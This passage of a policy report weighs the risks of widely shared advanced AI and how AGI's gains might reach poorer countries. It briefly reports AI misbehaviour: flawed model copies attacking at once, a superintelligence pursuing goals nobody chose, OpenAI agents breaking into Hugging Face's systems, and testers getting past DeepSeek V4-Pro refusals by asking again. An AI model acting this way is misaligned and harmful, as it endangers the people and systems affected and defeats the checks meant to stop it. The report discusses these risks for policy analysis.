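| 10 | None | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 million | None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million | 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 1 million | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.001% | 0.05% |

The calculation also assumes that the actors' risks are unrelated. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that a cheap civilisation-ending weapon is possible and that, if it is, each actor has a one-in-100,000 chance of using it each year. Each actor's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year falls from 63 percent to 10 percent. Correlation can also increase the danger. If a million people run copies of a model with a hidden flaw, many copies might attack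 at once and overwhelm a defence that could have stopped any one of them.

Some of the danger comes from people who mean well. Bostrom notes that when many people can each take an action alone, somebody almost certainly will. If 100 laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus to help vaccine research, and each had a 3 percent chance of deciding this was wise, the chance that at least one would publish would be 95 percent.

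At the middle of Herd's range, a single permanent ruler has a 5 percent chance of being truly horrible. A world of many actors with a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe reaches the same total risk in about five years, while one with a 0.01 percent yearly risk takes about 500. Distributed control would therefore be safer than a single ruler for centuries if defences were strong, but for only a few years if they were weak. However, survivors of a plague that killed 15 percent of humanity could rebuild, while a tyranny backed by superintelligence might never end. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run could therefore accept a higher risk of plague than of tyranny, unless the plague might kill everyone.

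### The price of watching everyone

Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, and censorship fails when someone else rediscovers the idea. Bostrom therefore thinks the only general protection against easy mass destruction is to catch people while they are preparing it. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

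Even a very accurate system for identifying plotters would flag many innocent people. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, it will flag about 100 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom expects that if easy-to-make nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would accept jailing innocent people in that ratio.

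He warns that the panopticon could protect despots from revolt, and he does not say that the world should build it. But he adds that it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A government could build it early and leave most of it switched off, though a later government could then switch it on for its own purposes.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a different approach in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, so that defence stays ahead of attack. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include air filters, rapid vaccines and software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. He thinks places that are easy to defend,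 such as mountainous Switzerland, have tended to support freer societies.

Fairly simple measures, such as air filters, could stop an epidemic if enough people used them. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections make the outbreak shrink, whoever designed the germ. For a virus as contagious as measles, which can spread from one person to about 15, the measures would have to prevent more than 93 percent of infections. But air filters would not stop a germ that spread through food, and installing them in most of the world's buildings would take years.

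Defenders of software have one natural advantage because developers can search a program for flaws before releasing it, using the same AI that attackers will use later. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible next step, the "self-healing network", in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run without waiting for vendors to do so.

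The balance between attack and defence can shift quickly in physical conflict. Russia has attacked Ukraine with drones that cost roughly $35,000 each, while a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs about $4 million. Ukraine later developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, but only because it had survived long enough to do so. Defenders would have no time to adapt to a weapon that could destroy a civilisation in one attack.

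### Deterrence among a few peers

A handful of states or companies with equally good AI might leave each other alone out of fear. Suppose a country keeps 100 units of whatever it values if nobody attacks, 80 if it strikes first, and nothing if it waits and a rival strikes. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 20 percent. With one rival that has a 3 percent chance of attacking, it should wait. With nine such rivals, the chance that at least one attacks is 24 percent, so it should strike.

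The threat of retaliation makes striking first less attractive. If a country that struck first would keep only 10 units, it should wait unless it thought an attack was more than 90 percent likely. Bostrom notes that many nuclear strategists think the superpowers had reached this kind of stability by the mid-1960s, when both had weapons that could survive a first strike, particularly on submarines. Before then, American plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. AI might help invent a technology that makes submarines easy to track, which could bring back the danger of a first strike. Herd thinks deterrence might last through a transition, but not after AI starts continually producing new weapons.

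Deterrence also does not stop someone who wants to die. It is a reasonable argument for stability among ten powerful actors, but a poor one for a million, because a group that large is much more likely to include such a person.

### Monitoring that no single party controls

If the world needs some surveillance, many parties could run it together. In one version, which Bostrom calls "structured transparency", several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. For example, a laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way of proving one fact without revealing others, to show that none of its DNA orders was on a list of dangerous sequences while keeping the orders private.

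In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin applied a similar idea to AI hardware. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. Because the same signatures would work for every chip, the bodies could pause all of them in an emergency but could not shut down only one country's chips.

Dividing permission among many bodies makes abuse less likely, but it also makes justified requests more likely to be blocked. Suppose seven bodies guard the recordings and any five of them can open them. If each body has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that five or more are corrupt is about 1 in 5,700. But if each has a 10 percent chance of refusing a justified request, the chance that three or more refuse, which is enough to block it, is 2.6 percent. The system would then miss more than 2 percent of attackers, even if it recognised all of them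 in time. With a million actors, missing 1 percent was already too many. These figures also depend on the bodies being independent, which they wouldn't be if two governments appointed all seven.

### Free use below a danger threshold

A society could let everyone use ordinary AI and restrict only the most dangerous kinds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would set limits by the number of calculations used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² calculations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and be monitored, and anything larger would be illegal. People could keep using existing AI.

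These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows. The limits would also weaken over time as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model trained at either limit after four years could match one that needs 64 times as much today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which goes further than the chip controls in Plan A. They acknowledge that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the current path creates more. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, so most countries would start without a vote.

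Control can be shared more widely than that without giving everybody a copy. A million citizens who elect the board of one AI project count as a single actor in the calculation above, because none of them can launch an attack alone. An egalitarian society could limit itself to ten dangerous systems and give everyone an equal vote over them. Without the protection of their own powerful AI, citizens would depend heavily on safeguards against a coup by the people who ran those systems.

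Each approach relies on different facts about attack and defence.

| Approach | Biology | Cyber | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive acceleration | Filters, vaccines and early detection can contain a new germ | Defenders can repair flaws before attackers exploit them | Protection is affordable and arrives in time |
| Deterrence | Investigators can trace a germ to someone who fears retaliation | A hacker can't disable the victim's ability to retaliate | Enough weapons survive a first strike |
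| Shared monitoring | Making a weapon looks different from ordinary research | Dangerous AI needs hardware that inspectors can find | Weapons factories are hard to hide |
| A danger threshold | Permitted AI adds little to what an attacker could already do | Defenders with stronger AI can protect everyone else | Permitted AI can't design weapons that upset the balance |

### How long limits on access last

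Powerful AI spreads quickly when nobody stops developers from publishing its weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

Open-weight models are somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders,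 so these results don't show how well either model would do against a well-protected company.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, based on a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap has started growing again. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2.

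On these figures, keeping a model closed gives defenders about half a year before something similar is available to anyone with enough hardware. That may be enough time to repair important software, but it is far too little to fit air filters in the world's schools and offices. AISI also points out that nobody can recall the copies once a model is published. The models' safeguards hardly hindered its testers, who could usually get past a refusal from DeepSeek's V4-Pro by asking again.

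### What attackers and defenders do with AI now

When a developer publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't installed it. This used to require scarce experts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help, and attacks that took full control of a Windows computer from 8 of 21 fixes. By late October an open model, GLM-5.3, could do some of this too. Epoch AI found that it could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users.

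Criminals are also quick to exploit newly disclosed security flaws. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, describes one flaw that attackers used 20 hours after disclosure and another that they used in under 10 hours. These cases don't prove that AI was responsible, but attacks this fast could hit a company that updates its computers once a month before it installs a fix.

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its head, Clem Delangue, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Both points seem right and suggest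 that AI currently helps well-run organisations much more than badly run ones. Automatic updates would help the badly run ones, because most of the attackers' advantage comes from the delay between writing a fix and installing it.

There is less evidence about biology. By December 2025, models did better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is a reason for concern, because lack of knowledge was one of Aum Shinrikyo's problems. But an attacker would still have to obtain, grow and spread a germ, and a model's good answers don't show that a beginner could do this.

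### Why superintelligence could be different

Nobody has yet used AI to cause a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, but this is weak evidence of safety. At 95 percent confidence, three years without one rules out only an average rate above one a year. The systems people could use in those years were also much weaker than the ones in dispute.

A four-month gap could also matter far more if AI progress sped up. If AI's ability to do some dangerous task doubles every four months, an open model four months behind is half as capable as the leader, but if it doubles every month, the open model is only one-sixteenth as capable. The leader might then win before anyone caught up, so widely available models would no longer balance its power.

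Current defences mostly deal with familiar kinds of attack. A programmer can repair a flaw that an AI has found, but nobody can prepare for a weapon that depends on unknown physics or biology. But superintelligence might help defenders more than attackers, by writing software without exploitable flaws or designing a vaccine within hours of an outbreak. We can't tell from results with today's models which effect would be larger. A superintelligence might also pursue harmful goals that none of its users chose, whereas today's attacks usually begin with a person who wants to do harm.

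### Tests that could narrow the disagreement

Researchers could give teams of attackers and defenders the same AI and equal budgets, then repeat the contest with each new generation of models. If the share of successful attacks kept falling, Buterin's approach would look much more promising for cyber security. If it rose even when the defenders installed every fix immediately, faster updates would not be enough to protect them.

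Public health researchers could install filters and ultraviolet lamps in some schools and offices but not others, and measure how much this reduced the spread of illness. A 30 percent reduction would help against flu but would not contain a serious engineered virus, while a 90 percent reduction would stop most known germs. Intelligence agencies could estimate how many people with the necessary skills have seriously tried to cause mass deaths, which would replace the invented one-in-a-million figure with a measured one. Governments could also build a small monitoring system under shared control, pay experts to try to evade or abuse it, and publish how often they succeeded.

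None of these tests can show whether a superintelligence would discover a cheap way to destroy civilisation. Until someone finds one or proves that none exists, people will have to decide how widely to share superintelligence without knowing.

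## Would the benefits reach countries that do not build AGI?

AGI could take jobs in countries that do not build it, but the taxes, shares and votes that might make up for the lost work mostly do not cross borders. An AI that keeps accounts for a dollar an hour could replace an accountant in Nairobi as easily as one in Ohio. The accountant in Ohio could vote for a tax on the AI's owners and might own part of the company through a public fund, while the one in Nairobi cannot vote in US elections and has no claim on an American fund.

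If one country's fund were shared with everyone in the world, each person would get very little. The $7 trillion that Sanders hopes to raise comes to about $850 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, and a 4 percent payout would give each of them $34 a year. If the whole payout went to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, they would each get $350 a year, which would matter a great deal to them. But American voters would have to give away all the income from a fund that their politicians had promised them.

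AI companies have mostly made their offers to Americans too. OpenAI's April paper focuses on the United States, though it adds that solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Elon Musk says he intends to give one SpaceX share to "every kid in America", according to *Safety net cue*, an editorial in India's Mint. The editorial calculates that paying ₹1,000 a month (roughly $11) to every Indian adult too poor to pay income tax would cost over ₹11 trillion a year, about a fifth of the central government's budget. It suggests instead giving citizens small portfolios of shares in state-owned companies and state-aided startups. That would cost less, but the shares would be in Indian companies, and most of the profits from AGI might go to companies elsewhere.

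### Losing the usual way out of poverty

Poor countries have usually become rich by exporting to rich ones. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that this has become faster over time, with South Korea industrialising more quickly than Japan, and China more quickly than South Korea. Each could import foreign machines and expertise and sell into large markets. But rich countries gained from this trade because labour abroad was cheap. If machines undercut even the lowest wages, companies might bring production home, as Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust argues in *The Missing Institution*. Clothes make up more than four-fifths of Bangladesh's exports, so capable sewing robots in the United States could do enormous damage to its economy.

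Workers abroad also send money home. The World Bank estimated that low- and middle-income countries received $685 billion in remittances in 2024, more than three times what rich countries gave in aid. If migrants lost their jobs, aid would have to more than quadruple to replace that money. The blog 12 Grams of Carbon argues that if an American company wins the race to build AGI, the United States can buy it and pay its citizens a dividend, but no other country can.

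People in poor countries would still be able to trade with each other. A farmer and a carpenter in Malawi can go on trading maize for chairs even if robots elsewhere make better chairs. Low pay also gives some protection, since a machine that costs $5 an hour would replace a worker in Ohio long before it replaced one who earns $1 an hour. But trade within a village doesn't earn the foreign currency that a country needs to buy medicines and fuel. Malawians might stay about as poor as they are now while the rest of the world became a hundred times richer.

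Yelizarova cites a 2017 estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which $1.7 trillion would go to the Global South, excluding China. Countries with about two-thirds of the world's people would thus get 11 percent of the gain. The dollar figures are too old to be very reliable, but nothing since 2017 suggests a much more equal split.

### What could cross the border

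In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would sign a contract to give away a share of any extremely large profits. The share would rise with profits. Companies might agree because the promise would cost them nothing unless their profits became that large. For example, a company might owe nothing on annual profits up to 1 percent of world output, or about $1.15 trillion, and 20 percent of anything above that. If it made $2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year, it would owe $170 billion, or $21 for each person in the world.

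Yelizarova doubts that the original clause would work, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits and keep postponing when they reach the threshold. Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, observes that the idea has mostly gone unused since its publication. He proposes starting immediately with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. Electricity use is much harder to hide than profit, but the fee would raise little money. All the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 million megawatt-hours in 2024, so even a $5 fee on all of it would have raised only about $2 billion, or 25 cents per person worldwide.

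Yelizarova proposes a global dividend. A fund owned by no single country would collect part of the gains from AI and make regular payments to individuals, starting with the poorest communities and expanding as the fund grew. Her suggested sources of money include shares in AI companies, taxes on capital, and fees from firms that replace much of their workforce. She also suggests that if AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright, the public could ask for an income in return.

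She prefers a legal entitlement to a payment that politicians can cut, as they did in Alaska. Her example is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue under tribal law. The tribe also holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. But recipients of a global dividend would depend on governments they couldn't vote out, whereas the Cherokee who receive the money elect the government that pays it.

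The proposals differ as much in who could stop them as in what they would give.

| Proposal | What people abroad would get | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A share of extraordinary profits | The company, by hiding profits, or its home government |
| Global dividend | Regular cash from a world fund | The governments and companies that pay into the fund |
| Access to models | Use of AI over the internet | The developer or its home government, within hours |
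| Local data centres | Computing power, tax revenue and a few jobs | Whoever can switch off the chips remotely, or the host government |
| Plan A's foreign payments | Cash from US permit fees | The US Congress or president |

Access to AI models would be the cheapest of these to provide and perhaps the most useful at first. A nurse in a village without a doctor could get expert advice for almost nothing. But when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users everywhere lost it for more than two weeks. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under Plan A foreigners could use the models, but companies would not have to publish the weights, so that terrorists couldn't strip out the safeguards. A supplier could therefore still cut off a whole country.

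A government can tax a data centre on its own soil or seize the building, which makes local hosting look more secure. But Plan A would let the United States and China stop advanced chips remotely, wherever they were, so a host country might end up with machines that worked only while both governments allowed it.

### Plan A's payments abroad

According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the US government in *AI 2040* pays about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year each, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The scenario leaves China out of these payments because China would have its own AI boom. Benzinga puts the dividend for American adults at $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million in 2035. Astral Codex Ten gives somewhat different American figures, and all these amounts allow for falling prices, so the ratio between the American and foreign payments is more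 informative than either amount.

If both payments began together, about 270 million American adults would at first receive $12.2 trillion and 4 billion people abroad would receive $4.8 trillion. Each American adult would get about 38 times as much as each recipient abroad, and by 2035 the ratio would be 100 to 1. The share of the money going abroad would fall from 28 percent to 13 percent over the same period.

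Even so, $1,200 is more than half of Kenya's current income per person, and $4.8 trillion is over 20 times all the foreign aid that rich countries gave in 2024. Nobody who received the payment would be as poor as hundreds of millions of people are today. According to a reader of the scenario's appendix, the foreign payment is smaller only because an equal one seemed implausible, even though the scenario assumes an unusually wise American government.

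### Why would a country keep paying?

A promise to share is hardest to believe when the country making it will later have no reason to keep it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A selfish government will keep paying as long as the payments cost less than the harm the recipients could otherwise do, whether by attacking it or by withholding something it needs. Suppose it pays $100 billion a year to countries that could otherwise cause $150 billion of damage through sabotage and war. If AGI then gives it defences that cut the expected damage to $20 billion, self-interest would justify only $20 billion of payments, and the government would pay the other $80 billion only out of legal obligation or conscience.

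Fear of war and sabotage would motivate payments mainly to countries that can cause a lot of trouble. Forethought raises the risk that excluded countries might steal the model or attack, which is a good reason to pay Russia but a much weaker one to pay Niger. Payments to limit migration have followed a similar pattern. In 2016 the European Union promised €6 billion to support refugees in Turkey in return for help stopping people from crossing to Greece. Turkey got the money because of its location, and many poorer countries with large refugee populations got far less.

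Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over technology, security guarantees and a share of the profits, because advanced chips depend on them. But these countries are already rich, and their leverage would last only until AGI helped someone build a second supply chain.

Sometimes a small, poor country has something irreplaceable. In 2024 the United States renewed agreements worth about $7 billion over twenty years with Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, in return for the right to keep other countries' armed forces out of a large part of the Pacific. That is roughly $2,000 a year for each inhabitant, far more per person than most African countries receive. The payments have continued for decades because the American military still wants that right.

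Treaties could turn a promise to share the benefits into a legal right. The European Union has moved money from its richer regions to its poorer ones for about fifty years, and the poorer members can veto its long-term budget. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea is closer to what AGI would require, since it makes states share the proceeds of something that poorer countries couldn't exploit themselves. A country that extracts oil from its seabed more than 200 nautical miles offshore has to pay up to 7 percent of the value for the benefit of other countries. However, the country with the best technology was able to stay outside the agreement. The United States never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed without waiting for the body the treaty set up.

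### What rich countries give when they don't have to

Trammell and Ho explain why transfers within a rich country, such as pensions, can last. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, courts funded by the others' taxes make him pay. But if a government stops sending money abroad, no court can make it pay, and other governments rarely punish it.

Rich countries spend far more on their own people than on people abroad. They spend about 8 percent of their national income on public pensions. In 2024 they gave 0.33 percent, or $212 billion, in foreign aid, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. The share given in aid was higher in the early 1960s, at about 0.5 percent, even though their people were much poorer then.

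Donor countries then cut aid. In March 2025 the US government said it had cancelled 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency, and in July it closed the agency. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. A 2015 British law sets a target of 0.7 percent, but ministers can miss it if they explain why to Parliament. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expected total aid to fall by 9 to 17 percent in 2025, after a 7 percent fall in 2024.

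This is strong evidence against relying on goodwill for any payment that someone's life depends on, but weaker evidence that goodwill would fall short in an age of plenty. If rich countries became a hundred times richer and still gave 0.33 percent, their aid would come to about $2,600 a year for each person in the world. That could end extreme poverty, provided they didn't cut the percentage as they got richer and no longer needed allies.

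*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes altruistic motives from a geopolitical one. States may share AI to support economic development or to help other countries control their own technology, or they may share it to gain cooperation or influence. The geopolitical motive is probably stronger for now. While the United States and China compete for partners, a poor country can ask each for a better offer. If either won that competition, the poor country would lose this bargaining power.

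### What cash did in Kenyan villages

Some of the largest trials of cash payments to poor people have taken place in Kenya. In one, the charity GiveDirectly paid adults in 195 villages, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared these villages with 100 that received no payments. Every adult in 44 villages was to get about $22.50 a month for twelve years. Adults in 80 villages got the same monthly amount for two years, and adults in the other 71 got about $500 in a single payment.

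After about two years, people in the villages with payments were working as much in total as people in the comparison villages, though many had moved from wage work to running small businesses. The lump sums and the twelve-year payments led people to start more businesses and earn more from them than the two-year payments did. People on the two-year and twelve-year plans had received the same amount by then, so the difference came from how long they expected the payments to last. Those who expected twelve years of payments could plan ahead, and many pooled their money in savings clubs to pay for larger investments.

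In another trial, Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied 653 villages. In about half of them, GiveDirectly had given poor households a one-off payment of about $1,000. They estimated that each dollar increased local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices hardly rose. Neighbours who received nothing also spent more, because recipients bought things from them. This effect might be much smaller after AGI, when people could spend their payments on cheap machine-made imports instead of local goods.

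A follow-up by Michael Walker and colleagues (2025) found that the $1,000 payments cut infant deaths among recipients by nearly half, with the greatest gains among families who lived near a health centre with a doctor. The cash paid for food and let pregnant women rest, but it couldn't bring doctors to villages that had none. Recipients also can't easily buy roads, honest courts or a reliable power grid, which need shared funding and a working government. A global dividend would need public services alongside it, and recipients would need enough political power at home to get them.

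The twelve-year payments come to $270 a year, so the $34 from a worldwide Sanders fund would cover about six weeks of them. Plan A's first payment would be more than four times as large.

### Three futures for the Global South

Lechuga López and Lara (2026) worry in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that many people will lose access to the economy well before machines take their jobs. They expect AI systems to make more of the decisions about credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes, and to favour people whose identity and transactions they can check. A woman who sells vegetables for cash may run an excellent business, but a lending system has no records to judge it by. Without a loan, she can't expand or build the records she would need to get one later.

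Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best, where a person lives no longer matters, because everyone has the same expert medical, educational and economic advice and AI helps governments become less corrupt. In the worst, the world economy no longer needs poor countries. Colonial powers exploited people for their labour, but an AI economy might need only land and minerals, which it could use with hardly any local help. Lechuga López and Lara think a middle course is most likely, in which rich people and companies, including the elites of poor countries, gain a great deal while everybody else slowly loses relevance without any clear moment of crisis.

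The paper offers no model or measurements, so its ranking of the three futures is a judgement. The Kenyan trials suggest that the problem of invisibility is partly solvable. Villagers with no credit history received their payments through M-Pesa, a mobile money service that works on the simplest phones, and lenders can read the records of those transfers. A government can read them too, and might use them to punish its critics. The fear of irrelevance is harder to answer, because giving someone a phone and an account doesn't give a rich country any reason to care about them.

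### What governments have asked for

Governments outside the United States and China have mostly asked for the means to build and adapt AI rather than for cash payments. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports that developing countries fear a new kind of digital colonialism if they can't adapt models to their own needs, and treats open-source AI as one way to avoid that. According to Stanford HAI's *A new economic world order may be based on sovereign AI*, most smaller countries are looking to local AI instead of the big American models. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion African AI fund, or about $40 per African.

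The United Nations has asked for much less. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion, or about 37 cents for each person in the world. In August 2025 the General Assembly also set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These let every country take part in discussions, but neither can require anyone to share anything.

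China has presented itself as the champion of wider access. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The offer serves China's interests, since countries that build on Chinese models are less dependent on American ones, but those countries might still benefit. The United States told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it totally rejected international efforts to control AI centrally, and it has preferred to sell American systems to its allies. In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi that supported spreading AI's benefits widely but did not commit any of them to provide money.

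### How to tell whether a promise is credible

Assets transferred before AGI arrives would be the most convincing evidence that other countries will share in the benefits, since a promise may not hold afterward. A company that gave a global fund 5 percent of its shares today would give recipients more security than one that pledged half of its 2040 profits. Recipients would be more secure still if the fund held assets in many countries, so that no single government could freeze most of them.

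Researchers could also watch who gets the early benefits. If the Netherlands and Taiwan obtain generous terms while countries with no chip factories get only training courses, then the sharing depends on leverage and will probably shrink as the leverage does. If AI companies' home governments make equally good offers to Niger and Malawi, altruism or law must be part of the reason.

Payments should continue even when the donor has a bad year. A scheme that had lasted through a recession and a change of governing party would deserve more trust than one that had existed only in good times, and it would deserve still more if a foreign recipient had sued the donor government and won. Access to AI is simpler to test, because a country could disconnect its hospitals and tax offices from foreign AI providers for a month and see whether those services kept working.
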